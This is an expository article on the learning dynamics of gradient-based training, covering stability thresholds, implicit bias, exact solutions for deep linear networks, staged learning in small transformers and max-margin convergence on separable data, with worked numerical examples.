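# Learning dynamics of gradient-based training: what optimisation theory can and cannot explain about trained neural networks

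## Gradient descent and the questions a theory of training must answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. Training searches for parameter values that bring the outputs on a set of examples close to the right answers. Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent, which computes how the error would change if each parameter changed a little, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The study of learning dynamics tries to derive the properties of the trained network from this repeated step.

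Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of such a system. The architecture is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters together. The data are pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The task is a loss L(θ), a single number that measures how badly the network does on those data. The learning rule is the update

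θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

in which the gradient ∇L lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. A researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss value along the way. The difficulty, as Simon and colleagues see it, comes from complexity: millions of parameters move at once, and the motion of each depends on the others.

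### The update and its idealisations

The smallest possible network has one parameter, f(x; θ) = θx. Let the only training example be x = 2 with correct output 6, and let the loss be ½(2θ − 6)², which is zero at θ = 3. At θ = 0 the gradient is −12. With η = 0.1, the first step moves θ to 1.2 and reduces the loss from 18 to 6.48. The second moves θ to 1.92 and reduces the loss to 2.33. Each step multiplies the distance from θ to 3 by 0.6.

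Real training sets are too large to compute the full gradient at every step, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Suppose the toy problem has a second example, x = 1 with correct output 4, and the loss is the average over the two. At θ = 0 their gradients are −12 and −4. Full-batch gradient descent uses the average and moves θ by 0.8, while SGD with batches of one moves it by 1.2 or 0.4, depending on the draw. The average loss is lowest at θ = 3.2, where the two gradients are 0.8 and −0.8. They cancel in the average, but any single draw still pushes θ away, so with a fixed learning rate SGD keeps fluctuating around the minimum. The fluctuations can die out if the model fits every example exactly, because then each example's gradient is zero.

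Gradient flow is the idealisation in the other direction, with infinitely small steps and no noise. It replaces the update with the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where time t corresponds to t/η steps of gradient descent. In the one-example problem, the distance to the solution becomes 3e^(−4t), which is 0.41 at t = 0.5. Gradient descent reaches the same time after 50 steps with η = 0.01, when the distance is 0.39, and after five steps with η = 0.1, when the distance is 0.23. Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that many theorems concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse. How well gradient flow describes an actual run depends on the curvature of the loss.

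The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes that curvature. With one parameter it is a single number, 4 in the example above. The two-parameter loss ½(20u² + v²) forms a valley with steep walls in the u direction and a gently sloping floor in the v direction, and its Hessian has eigenvalues 20 and 1. The largest eigenvalue, here 20, is called the sharpness.

### The threshold at 2/η

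Take a loss with one parameter and constant curvature S, L(x) = ½Sx². Its gradient is Sx, so the update is

x → x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is below 1/η, this factor is between 0 and 1, and x shrinks steadily. If S is between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is between −1 and 0, so x crosses the minimum at every step but still gets closer to it. If S is above 2/η, x crosses the minimum and moves further from it at every step. With η = 0.01, 2/η is 200. At S = 190 the factor is −0.9, and 50 steps shrink the error to about half a per cent of its starting value. At S = 210 the factor is −1.1, and 50 steps increase the error about 117-fold.

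With several parameters, a quadratic loss splits into independent copies of this calculation, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with the eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the threshold is 22.2 and the two factors are −0.8 and 0.91, so gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11, the threshold drops to 18.2 and the factors become −1.2 and 0.89, so gradient descent diverges along the steep direction while still converging along the gentle one.

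The classical guarantee extends this to losses that are not quadratic. Suppose that the sharpness is at most M everywhere on the segment between the old parameters and the new ones. A second-order expansion then gives

L(new) ≤ L(old) − η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L‖²,

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. The subtracted term is positive as long as M is below 2/η and the gradient is not zero. So if the sharpness stays below 2/η, every step lowers the loss.

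On a convex loss, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, this is enough to reach the minimum, since any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Kim (2024), in *A Proof of the Exact Convergence Rate of Gradient Descent*, proved the exact worst-case rate for every learning rate between 0 and 2/M, where M now bounds the sharpness over the whole space. For η = 1/M, the loss after N steps exceeds its minimum by at most M‖θ(0) − θ*‖²/(4N + 2), where θ* is a minimiser. Some convex loss attains this bound, so improving it requires further assumptions.

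### What the guarantee leaves open for networks

Network losses are not convex. A network with two weights in a row, f(x; a, b) = abx, is enough to show this. With one example, x = 1, and correct output 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². This loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but ½ at (0, 0), halfway between them. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. The inequality above still holds on such a loss, but it guarantees only that the gradient cannot stay large forever, because each step lowers the loss and the total possible decrease is limited. *Exact worst-case convergence rates of gradient descent* (Rotaru, Glineur and Patrinos, 2024) therefore bounds the smallest gradient met along the way in the nonconvex case, where methods that use only gradients cannot guarantee a global minimum. A small gradient may mean a good solution, a plateau, or a point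 like (0, 0).

The sharpness is also not known in advance. In the two-weight network, the sharpness at a zero-loss solution is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so no single M bounds it over the whole space. It can also change greatly during training. Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow numerically on a VGG, a standard image-classification network, and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 at the start to a peak of 2227.6. A learning rate of 0.3 meets the condition at the start, but at the peak the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009. For many of their networks, though not all, gradient descent stayed close to gradient flow until the sharpness reached 2/η, and at ordinary learning rates training then went past this threshold without diverging. The condition is therefore sufficient for progress but evidently not necessary.

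A third gap would remain even if training always reached the lowest possible loss. Modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network with about 1.65 million parameters, or about 33 per training image, could fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 even with randomly assigned labels. Many parameter settings have the same training loss, so a guarantee about the loss does not distinguish between them.

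*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) illustrates such a case with the single example x = (1, 2), whose correct output is 1. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ fits it whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so the solutions form a line. The gradient of the squared loss is the current error times x, so every step moves the weights along (1, 2) and never along (2, −1), where the Hessian has eigenvalue zero. Starting from (0, 0), the weights can only reach multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that solves the equation is (0.2, 0.4). With η = 0.1 and the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)², the weights move to (0.1, 0.2) and then (0.15, 0.3), halving the remaining distance at each step.

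This is the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector. Any other solution differs from it by a multiple of (2, −1), which is perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem any other solution is longer. From a different starting point, gradient descent reaches the solution nearest to that point. A different optimiser can reach a different solution. Sign descent, for example, uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves every weight by the same amount. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adopts it as a tractable stand-in for the widely used optimiser Adam. On this problem, sign descent changes both weights equally. The table gives the result of each procedure, with sufficiently small steps, and the output on a new input, (2, −1).

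| Procedure | Solution | Norm | Output on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | 1 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All three fit the training example perfectly. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of the solutions that fit the data equally well rather than others, even though the loss does not favour them. For linear models with fewer equations than unknowns, Gunasekar and colleagues show that if gradient descent converges, the solution it reaches depends only on the starting point, not on the learning rate or the random choice of batches. By contrast, natural gradient descent, which rescales each step by a local measure of distance, reaches different solutions of this same equation at different learning rates.

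Nonlinear networks are harder to describe in this way. Vardi reports that even for a single ReLU neuron, a unit that outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, there is in general no non-trivial function of the weights that gradient flow minimises among the solutions. However, if gradient flow starts from zero and reaches a zero-loss solution, the norm of that solution is at most twice the smallest possible.

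### Four questions, and what counts as an answer

The classical guarantee addresses whether training reaches a low loss, but only partly for neural networks. The question of implicit bias is which of the many low-loss solutions training reaches.

A theory of training must explain the order in which a network learns things. For example, in the valley with curvatures 20 and 1, gradient flow reduces the error in the steep direction to 14 per cent of its initial size by time 0.1, when the error in the gentle direction is still at 90 per cent. Training that stops then has fitted one feature of the problem and barely begun to fit the other, and a loss curve alone would not show which feature had been fitted.

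The last question is how the solution behaves on inputs outside the training set, which even a complete account of implicit bias can leave unanswered. Zhang and colleagues computed the smallest-norm solution directly for a linear problem built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On the raw images, its norm was about 220 and it misclassified 1.2 per cent of the test digits. After they passed the images through a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 per cent. The norm alone is therefore a poor guide to test error, even where theory predicts exactly which solution training will reach. The comparison does not show that large norms are good, because the two norms refer to different representations of the images.

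A theory of training should be judged by whether it makes quantitative predictions that follow from stated assumptions and hold on networks that were not designed to satisfy them, because plausible stories about any of these questions are easy to tell after training. Simon and colleagues, who argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging, ask for something close to this. They want claims that can be checked with simple, repeatable measurements, and an explicit account of where the theory breaks down. By this standard, a proven result can fail to explain how real networks train, and an unproven one can help explain it. Kim's theorem is exact, but it assumes convexity, which networks lack. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derive their equations informally but use them to predict numerically the smoothed loss curves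 of practical networks, which makes their work the better candidate for an explanation of how those networks train. Their predictions cover full-batch training, and they leave the extension to SGD, which practitioners use, as an open problem.

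## Deep linear networks: training that can be solved exactly

A deep linear network has no nonlinear functions between its layers, so it only multiplies its input by a series of matrices. With two layers, the output is f(x) = W₂W₁x. The single matrix W = W₂W₁ gives the same function, so extra layers add nothing to what the network can represent. The output is linear in x but not in the weights, because the two matrices multiply each other, so doubling both quadruples the output. As a result, the squared loss is convex in W but nonconvex in W₁ and W₂ together. Any plateau or bias toward certain solutions that appears when training the layered network, but not when training a single matrix, must therefore come from this multiplication.

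### One equation per mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found conditions under which this training has a formula. They assumed whitened inputs, meaning that different input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The data then matter only through Σ, the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs, and gradient flow reads

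dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁),  dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

A singular value decomposition writes Σ as a sum of modes. Each mode pairs one pattern in the input with one pattern in the output, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. The other assumption concerns the initial weights. W₁ must send each input pattern to its own direction in the hidden layer, and W₂ must send that direction on to the matching output pattern. Weights that start aligned in this way stay aligned, and the modes never interact. Two numbers describe each mode, its strength a in the first layer and b in the second:

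da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab).

The network's version of the mode has strength u = ab. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal they remain equal, a² + b² is 2u, and the equation becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The factor u makes early growth proportional to what is already there, so a mode that starts near zero grows exponentially but stays invisible for a while. The factor s − u slows the growth as the mode approaches its target. Separating the variables and integrating gives an S-shaped curve,

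u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀),

which reaches half of s at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

If two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both start from u₀ = 0.001, the strong mode reaches half strength at t ≈ 1.04 and the weak one at t ≈ 3.45. The loss is ½(4 − u₁)² + ½(1 − u₂)², where u₁ and u₂ are the strengths of the strong and weak modes.

| Time | Strong mode (target 4) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
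|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2.5 | 4.00 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The loss stays near 8.5, drops to about 0.5, lingers there and then drops to zero. A single matrix trained on the same data has no such plateaus. Its modes obey dw/dt = s − w, so starting from zero they all reach half strength at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The deep network's formula also predicts that dividing u₀ by ten delays a mode by about 1.15/s, which is 0.29 for the strong mode and 1.15 for the weak one, so smaller initial weights push the stages further apart.

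Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a binary tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights, without any alignment, followed the predicted curves reasonably well. So did a network with tanh units, which are nearly linear for small inputs and saturate for large ones, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

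### Plateaus, saddles and depth

Each plateau occurs near weights where the gradient vanishes. In the two-mode example, this happens when the strengths are (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) or (4, 1). Only the last is a minimum. The others are saddles, where the loss falls in some directions and rises or stays level in the rest. Training starts near (0, 0), leaves it along the fastest-growing direction, passes close to (4, 0) and ends at (4, 1). Researchers call such a path saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

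With N weight matrices instead of two, a mode whose layers all start equal follows

du/dt = N·u^(2 − 2/N)·(s − u).

For N = 2, the initial growth rate is proportional to u. For N = 3, it is proportional to u^(4/3), which is much smaller when u is small, and the exponent approaches 2 as N increases. Adding layers therefore lengthens the delay before the mode rises, but the rise itself stays short. Suppose s = 1 and every layer starts at strength 0.032. In the two-layer network, the mode reaches half strength at time 3.45 and takes 2.2 to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. In the three-layer network, it reaches half strength at time 30.8 but takes 2.0 to make the same rise. On a plot of the whole run, the deeper network's curve looks almost like a step.

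### What gradient flow conserves

Multiplying a by some factor and dividing b by the same factor leaves ab, and so the loss, unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the gradient has no component in the direction (a, −b), and gradient flow never moves in that direction. This means that a·da/dt − b·db/dt = 0, so a² − b² keeps its initial value throughout training. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a case of Noether's theorem, under which symmetries give rise to conserved quantities. For whole layers the conserved quantity is the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, and in a deeper linear network every pair of adjacent layers has a conserved matrix of this form.

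The conserved quantity settles a question of implicit bias. In the two-weight network abx with target 1, gradient flow from (0.1, 0.1) must end at the zero-loss solution where a² = b², at (1, 1). From (3, 0) it must end where a² − b² = 9, at about (3.02, 0.33). The path is also different. Writing c for a² − b², the general equation for the strength is

du/dt = √(c² + 4u²)·(s − u).

When c is large, the square root is almost constant, so u approaches s exponentially without a plateau. In the run from (3, 0), the larger weight changes by less than one per cent. This resembles lazy training, in which weights hardly move while the output changes.

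Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact solution to two-layer networks whose conserved matrix is any multiple λ of the identity. The initial weights need not align with the data, but the inputs must still be white and the hidden layer must be exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. They found that the difference in scale between layers can affect the type of training as much as the overall scale does. LeCun initialisation, a standard random scheme, comes close to meeting their condition on the conserved matrix in very wide networks.

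Real training uses finite steps, which break the law slightly. One step of gradient descent on the two-weight loss multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(s − ab)², so with η = 0.01 and an error of 1, a² − b² shrinks by 0.01 per cent. Nonlinear units also break the law. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves that for an activation function σ, the difference in squared size between adjacent layers changes at a rate governed by zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit. This expression is zero for linear units. For tanh it is about −2z³/3 when z is near zero, so the balance between layers approximately holds while the signals in the network remain small.

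### Low rank, and why no norm describes it

When the data leave some of the matrix undetermined, learning strong modes first biases training toward some solutions over others. The standard test is matrix completion, where some entries of a matrix are known and the task is to fill in the rest. For example, a 2×2 matrix W might have known entries w₁₁ = 1, w₁₂ = 2 and w₂₁ = 2. If training adjusts W directly, the missing w₂₂ has zero gradient and stays where it started. If training adjusts two factors with W = W₂W₁, every factor entry that affects w₂₂ also affects a known entry. From very small weights, one mode grows well ahead of the other and can fit all three known entries by itself, which forces w₂₂ close to 4. The resulting matrix has approximately rank one, where rank is the number of modes with nonzero strength.

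Simon and colleagues report that small initial weights, greater depth, noise from small batches and an explicit penalty on squared weights all strengthen this bias. They also mention the hypothesis that the bias helps generalisation, because strong modes tend to carry signal and weak modes tend to carry noise. Kumar and Haupt (2025) say in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* that rigorous guarantees exist for matrix factorisation and for some two-layer problems with indirect measurements of the matrix.

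Razin and Cohen (2020) argued in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* that the bias is not the minimisation of any norm, including the usual candidate, the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). The bias would then differ from that of the linear models for which gradient descent finds the shortest weight vector. In their example, the known entries are w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 1 and w₂₂ = 0, and w₁₁ is missing. Any norm is smallest at some finite value of w₁₁, which is zero for the nuclear norm.

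If two or more square factors start balanced and their product has a positive determinant, gradient flow keeps that determinant positive. As a singular value of the product approaches zero, its rate of change shrinks at least in proportion, as with u in du/dt = 2u(s − u), so it cannot reach zero in finite time. The positive determinant means that w₁₁w₂₂ > w₁₂w₂₁. As the loss approaches zero, w₁₂w₂₁ approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so w₁₁ and every norm of the matrix must grow without limit. The matrix still gets closer to rank one. At w₁₁ = 100, the completed matrix has singular values of about 100 and 0.01.

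The example is tiny and needs a positive determinant at the start, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that some norm explains matrix completion in general. Razin and Cohen suggested that a notion of rank would describe the bias better.

### Initial scale and sparsity

Diagonal linear networks allow a sharper answer, since a function that training minimises is known for them. These networks multiply the weights for each input coordinate separately. In a common two-layer version, the coefficient of coordinate i is βᵢ = pᵢ² − nᵢ², where the second term allows negative values. All p and n start at the same scale α. As Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, recount, gradient flow on the squared loss then reaches the solution that minimises the sum over coordinates of α²q(βᵢ/α²), with

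q(z) = 2 − √(z² + 4) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

When α is large, z is small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so training converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squares. When α is small, z is large and q(z) grows roughly like |z| ln|z|. The logarithm is nearly the same for every coefficient of ordinary size, so training approximately minimises the sum of absolute values. This favours sparse solutions, which have many zero coefficients.

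The single equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 1 illustrates the transition. Minimising the function above gives β₁ = 2α² sinh(μ) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(2μ), with μ chosen so that the equation holds.

| Initial scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.496 |

The first row is close to the smallest-norm solution (0.2, 0.4), which an ordinary linear model reaches from zero. The last row is close to the sparse solution (0, 0.5). Both coefficients grow multiplicatively, and the second has twice the exponent, so the longer they must grow from a tiny starting value, the smaller the first becomes relative to the second.

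Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extended this kind of result from gradient flow to gradient descent and SGD, for any number of layers. Finite steps act like a change in the initial scale that depends on the whole path of training and disappears as the learning rate goes to zero. Earlier analyses of deep diagonal networks needed exponentially small learning rates, whereas the new error bound is linear in the learning rate. These results are for the squared loss. For classification losses that reach zero only at infinite weights, the corresponding bias is towards a large margin between the classes.

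### Staged learning in small transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply weight matrices. Their attention mechanism uses a product of query and key matrices to compute how much each earlier token, or piece of text, contributes to a prediction. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, put fully connected, convolutional and attention networks into one framework, in which training moves from solutions that need few units to ones that need more. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. For linear networks, the framework gives the familiar increase in rank.

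The closest experimental counterpart to the two-mode example comes from Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. They trained single-block transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve. The twelve positions formed three groups of four with decreasing influence, corresponding to the singular values. In a run with three attention heads, all of them first concentrated on the most influential group, at about step 60. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head concentrated on a different group. In between, the model's predictions came close to those of transformers with access to only four tokens, and then only eight. When all groups had equal influence, there were two stages instead of three.

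Yüksel and colleagues also varied the scale of the initial attention weights in a simplified version of the model whose value matrices started at zero. Smaller scales slowed learning, in line with the delay in the linear formula. At a scale of zero, the model learned only the first pattern, because identical heads receive identical gradients and so cannot learn different patterns. Reducing the training data also reduced the number of stages. With 600 samples, the model gave almost no weight to the third group, even though it was overfitting.

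Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, derived a related sequence for a one-layer transformer with initial weights of scale ε. The training data came from a random process with one frequent token and many rare ones.

1. The input embeddings and the output matrix grow first and become nearly rank one, after a time proportional to ln(1/ε), as in a two-layer linear network. The attention weights remain small because their gradient vanishes at the origin.
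2. Attention then grows and concentrates on the frequent token.
3. The embeddings readjust and weaken that concentration.
4. Small differences among the rare tokens open a new embedding direction, and the cycle begins again.

Chen and colleagues report the same pattern on WikiText (encyclopaedia text) and TinyStories (simple stories), but the derivation covers only the artificial data.

In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation* (2026), transformers trained on sequences generated by branching grammar rules also learned simple context statistics first. Their loss in the initial stage matched the calculated loss of a predictor that uses only trigrams, or groups of three tokens, and they learned the grammar rules in later stages. Small initial weights can encourage this order without speeding up learning. In modular addition, a task known for generalisation that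 arrives long after memorisation, every number token has the same relation to the answer when considered alone. *Context Staircase* (2026) notes that a small initialisation can therefore delay learning on this task, because it emphasises the simplest statistics, which contain nothing useful here.

A larger experiment complicates the idea that stages follow a simple ranking by strength. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a four-layer transformer with about two million parameters on a puzzle in which potions change the properties of stones. They used 1,571 sets of rules, or "chemistries", and kept a tenth for validation. Each chemistry connects eight stones as the corners of a cube, and the model had to infer the effects of potions missing from its examples. Between epochs 20 and 100 (an epoch is one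 pass through the training data), it learned to choose among the eight stones present instead of all 108 possible ones. By about epoch 240, it could name the right stone if its guess fell in the correct half of the cube, but it still picked the correct half only at chance. It learned to pick the correct half by about epoch 320.

The model learned to choose the correct half later, although one would expect this coarser decision to come first. Saha and colleagues traced the reversal to a reward value attached to each stone, which let the model identify neighbouring stones before it had learned the cube's structure. Two of the three neighbours are in the wrong half, and accuracy on the choice of half dipped for a time. The experiment shows what the model learned at each stage, but a plateau in accuracy alone does not establish that the weights were near a saddle.

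Interventions on the weights give better evidence about causes. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that a transformer learned without a significant plateau when its query and key weights started at their final values. The plateau remained when the embeddings or feed-forward layers started at their final values instead. For the tasks in that study, the delay therefore comes from learning the attention pattern.

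### What remains unproved

For deep nonlinear networks, the firm results mostly concern the first departure from the origin. Rawal and DeWeese calculated how long this departure takes under gradient flow when the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary scale. The time does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like ε^(−(r−2)) for larger r. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the time by about 1.5 with two small layers, 10 with three and 100 with four. Simulations for r from 1 to 6 closely matched these results after they had set one constant for each r.

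Their networks had a single output, and when they left the saddle they learned all the features of the target that correlate with the input together instead of one after another. This is compatible with the linear theory, because with one output Σ has a single row and so only one mode. The first escape therefore cannot by itself produce a sequence of stages. The theory also requires some linear correlation between input and target, because without it the network receives no first-order signal.

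For ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the best direction of escape from the origin is biased towards low rank in its deeper layers. The largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so at layer 16 it is at least twice any other. They suggest, but do not prove, that training then continues from saddle to saddle. Kumar and Haupt proved that gradient flow can stay for a long time near a later saddle where some neurons are switched off, if it starts close enough to that saddle. In their experiments, gradient descent then moved towards another saddle of the same kind. They describe a proof for the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proves a sequence of such steps, but only for two-layer networks, Gaussian data and a restricted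 class of target functions.

Ordinary training also breaks the assumptions behind the exact formula. In shallow networks, alignment seems the least serious assumption to break, since small random weights followed the formula's curves so well. It matters more in deep networks. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on MNIST and found that learning time grew with depth when the initial weights were scaled Gaussian, but not when they were random orthogonal matrices. A product of many Gaussian matrices amplifies a few directions and suppresses nearly all the rest, while a product of orthogonal matrices preserves the length of every vector.

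Without whitening, the order of learning depends on how much each input pattern varies as well as how strongly it affects the output. If an aligned mode's input pattern has variance v, the two-layer equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − vu), and the mode ends at strength s/v. Two patterns with equal effect on the output but variances 4 and 1 have s = 4 and s = 1, so the network learns the first much earlier only because it varies more. If the inputs' main patterns of variation do not match the modes' input patterns, the modes interact and the separate equations no longer apply.

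The assumption of small initial weights is the hardest to give up because the plateaus depend on it. Standard initialisation keeps signals at roughly constant size from layer to layer, so the network starts well away from the saddle at the origin. The noise and finite steps of SGD may also matter. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that they can erase structure that gradient flow might preserve from the initial weights. Even a network that starts with small weights and is nearly linear eventually enters its nonlinear range, where Saxe and colleagues did not expect their solutions to remain accurate.

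## Separable data: which classifier training selects

The squared loss of the linear networks above can reach zero at finite weights. Classifiers are usually trained on a logistic loss. When the model can classify the data perfectly, this loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. There is no final set of weights, so the question is which direction the weights point as they grow.

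Each example has an input x and a label y, either +1 or −1. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x, and its logistic loss on the example is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). The data are linearly separable if some w gives every example the right sign. Multiplying such a w by ten makes every y w·x ten times larger, which lowers the loss. The predictions stay the same because they depend only on the direction of w, which fixes the boundary w·x = 0.

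Many directions can separate the same data. The margin of a direction w is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example, which equals the smallest value of y w·x/‖w‖. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest margin. This is the direction of ŵ, the shortest vector for which y w·x ≥ 1 on every example. A support vector machine is designed to compute ŵ, but the logistic loss contains no term for the margin. The theorem holds for any starting point and any learning rate below a stability limit.

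### Why the nearest examples take over

When y w·x is large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−y w·x), and an example's weight in the gradient shrinks at the same exponential rate. Take two positive examples, a near one at (2, 1) and a far one at (3, 4). The max-margin vector ŵ = (0.4, 0.2) gives them scores of 1 and 2. If w = gŵ, the far example's weight in the gradient is e^(−g) times the near one's, a ratio of 0.37 at g = 1 and 0.00005 at g = 10. Eventually almost all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, and w grows along a combination of them. Soudry and colleagues show that such a combination satisfies the optimality conditions for the largest margin.

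Gradient descent from zero starts in a different direction. Its first step follows the sum of the two examples, (5, 5), which is 18 degrees away from ŵ. For gradient flow on the exponential loss, the turn has an exact description. Write w = a(2, 1) + b(3, 4). Then

da/dt = e^(−5a − 10b),  db/dt = e^(−10a − 25b).

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives e^(15b) = 4 − 3e^(−5a). So b never exceeds (ln 4)/15, or about 0.09, while a keeps growing roughly like (ln t)/5. The far example's contribution to the weights persists but becomes small compared with a.

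| Time | Loss | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18.4° |
| 10³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1° |
| 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7° |
| 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.9° |

The theorem shows the same behaviour in general, with w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t), where ρ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the error in the direction of w(t) shrinks only like 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the directional error. Halving that error again takes 10¹² steps in total.

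Soudry and colleagues suggest that training can remain useful after the classifier gets every training example right, since the margin may still be improving. The test loss can rise meanwhile, because larger weights increase the loss on any test example that the classifier still gets wrong. However, Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that the classifier can generalise well long before it nears its limit, as it already has a large enough margin on enough of the data by then.

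### The same data under a different optimiser

If the training data contains only the near example, (2, 1), the gradient is always a negative multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero moves along (2, 1). Sign descent from zero changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1). Both procedures drive the loss to zero, but the weights from gradient descent give the input (2, −3) a positive score, while those from sign descent give it a negative one.

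Both are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step of a given length that lowers the loss fastest to first order. The best step depends on how one measures length. With Euclidean length, it follows the negative gradient. The max norm measures a vector by its largest absolute entry, so once one weight has moved, moving the others by the same amount adds no length. Every weight therefore moves by the full amount, which is sign descent. If length is the sum of absolute entries, the best step moves only the weight with the largest gradient. This is coordinate descent, which here moves along (1, 0).

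The table gives the margin of each direction on the example, w·x divided by the length of w in each norm.

| Direction | Euclidean norm | Max norm | Sum of absolute entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), gradient descent | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| (1, 1), sign descent | 2.12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0), coordinate descent | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, on separable data, steepest descent with respect to any norm selects the linear classifier with the largest margin in that norm.

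### From lines to networks

A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α^L. A three-layer ReLU network without bias terms or skip connections has degree 3, so doubling its weights multiplies its output by eight. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss, but only the direction of the weight vector affects which classes it predicts.

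Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, analysed gradient flow on these networks. As Vardi recounts, they proved that if the loss ever becomes small enough, it goes on to zero and the weights θ converge in direction. The limit points towards a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y f(x; θ) ≥ 1 for every example.

Stationary here means the point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the counterpart of a zero gradient for problems with constraints. For a linear classifier the problem is convex, and only the max-margin solution satisfies the KKT conditions. For a nonlinear network, or even a linear one with several layers, a KKT point may not be a local optimum.

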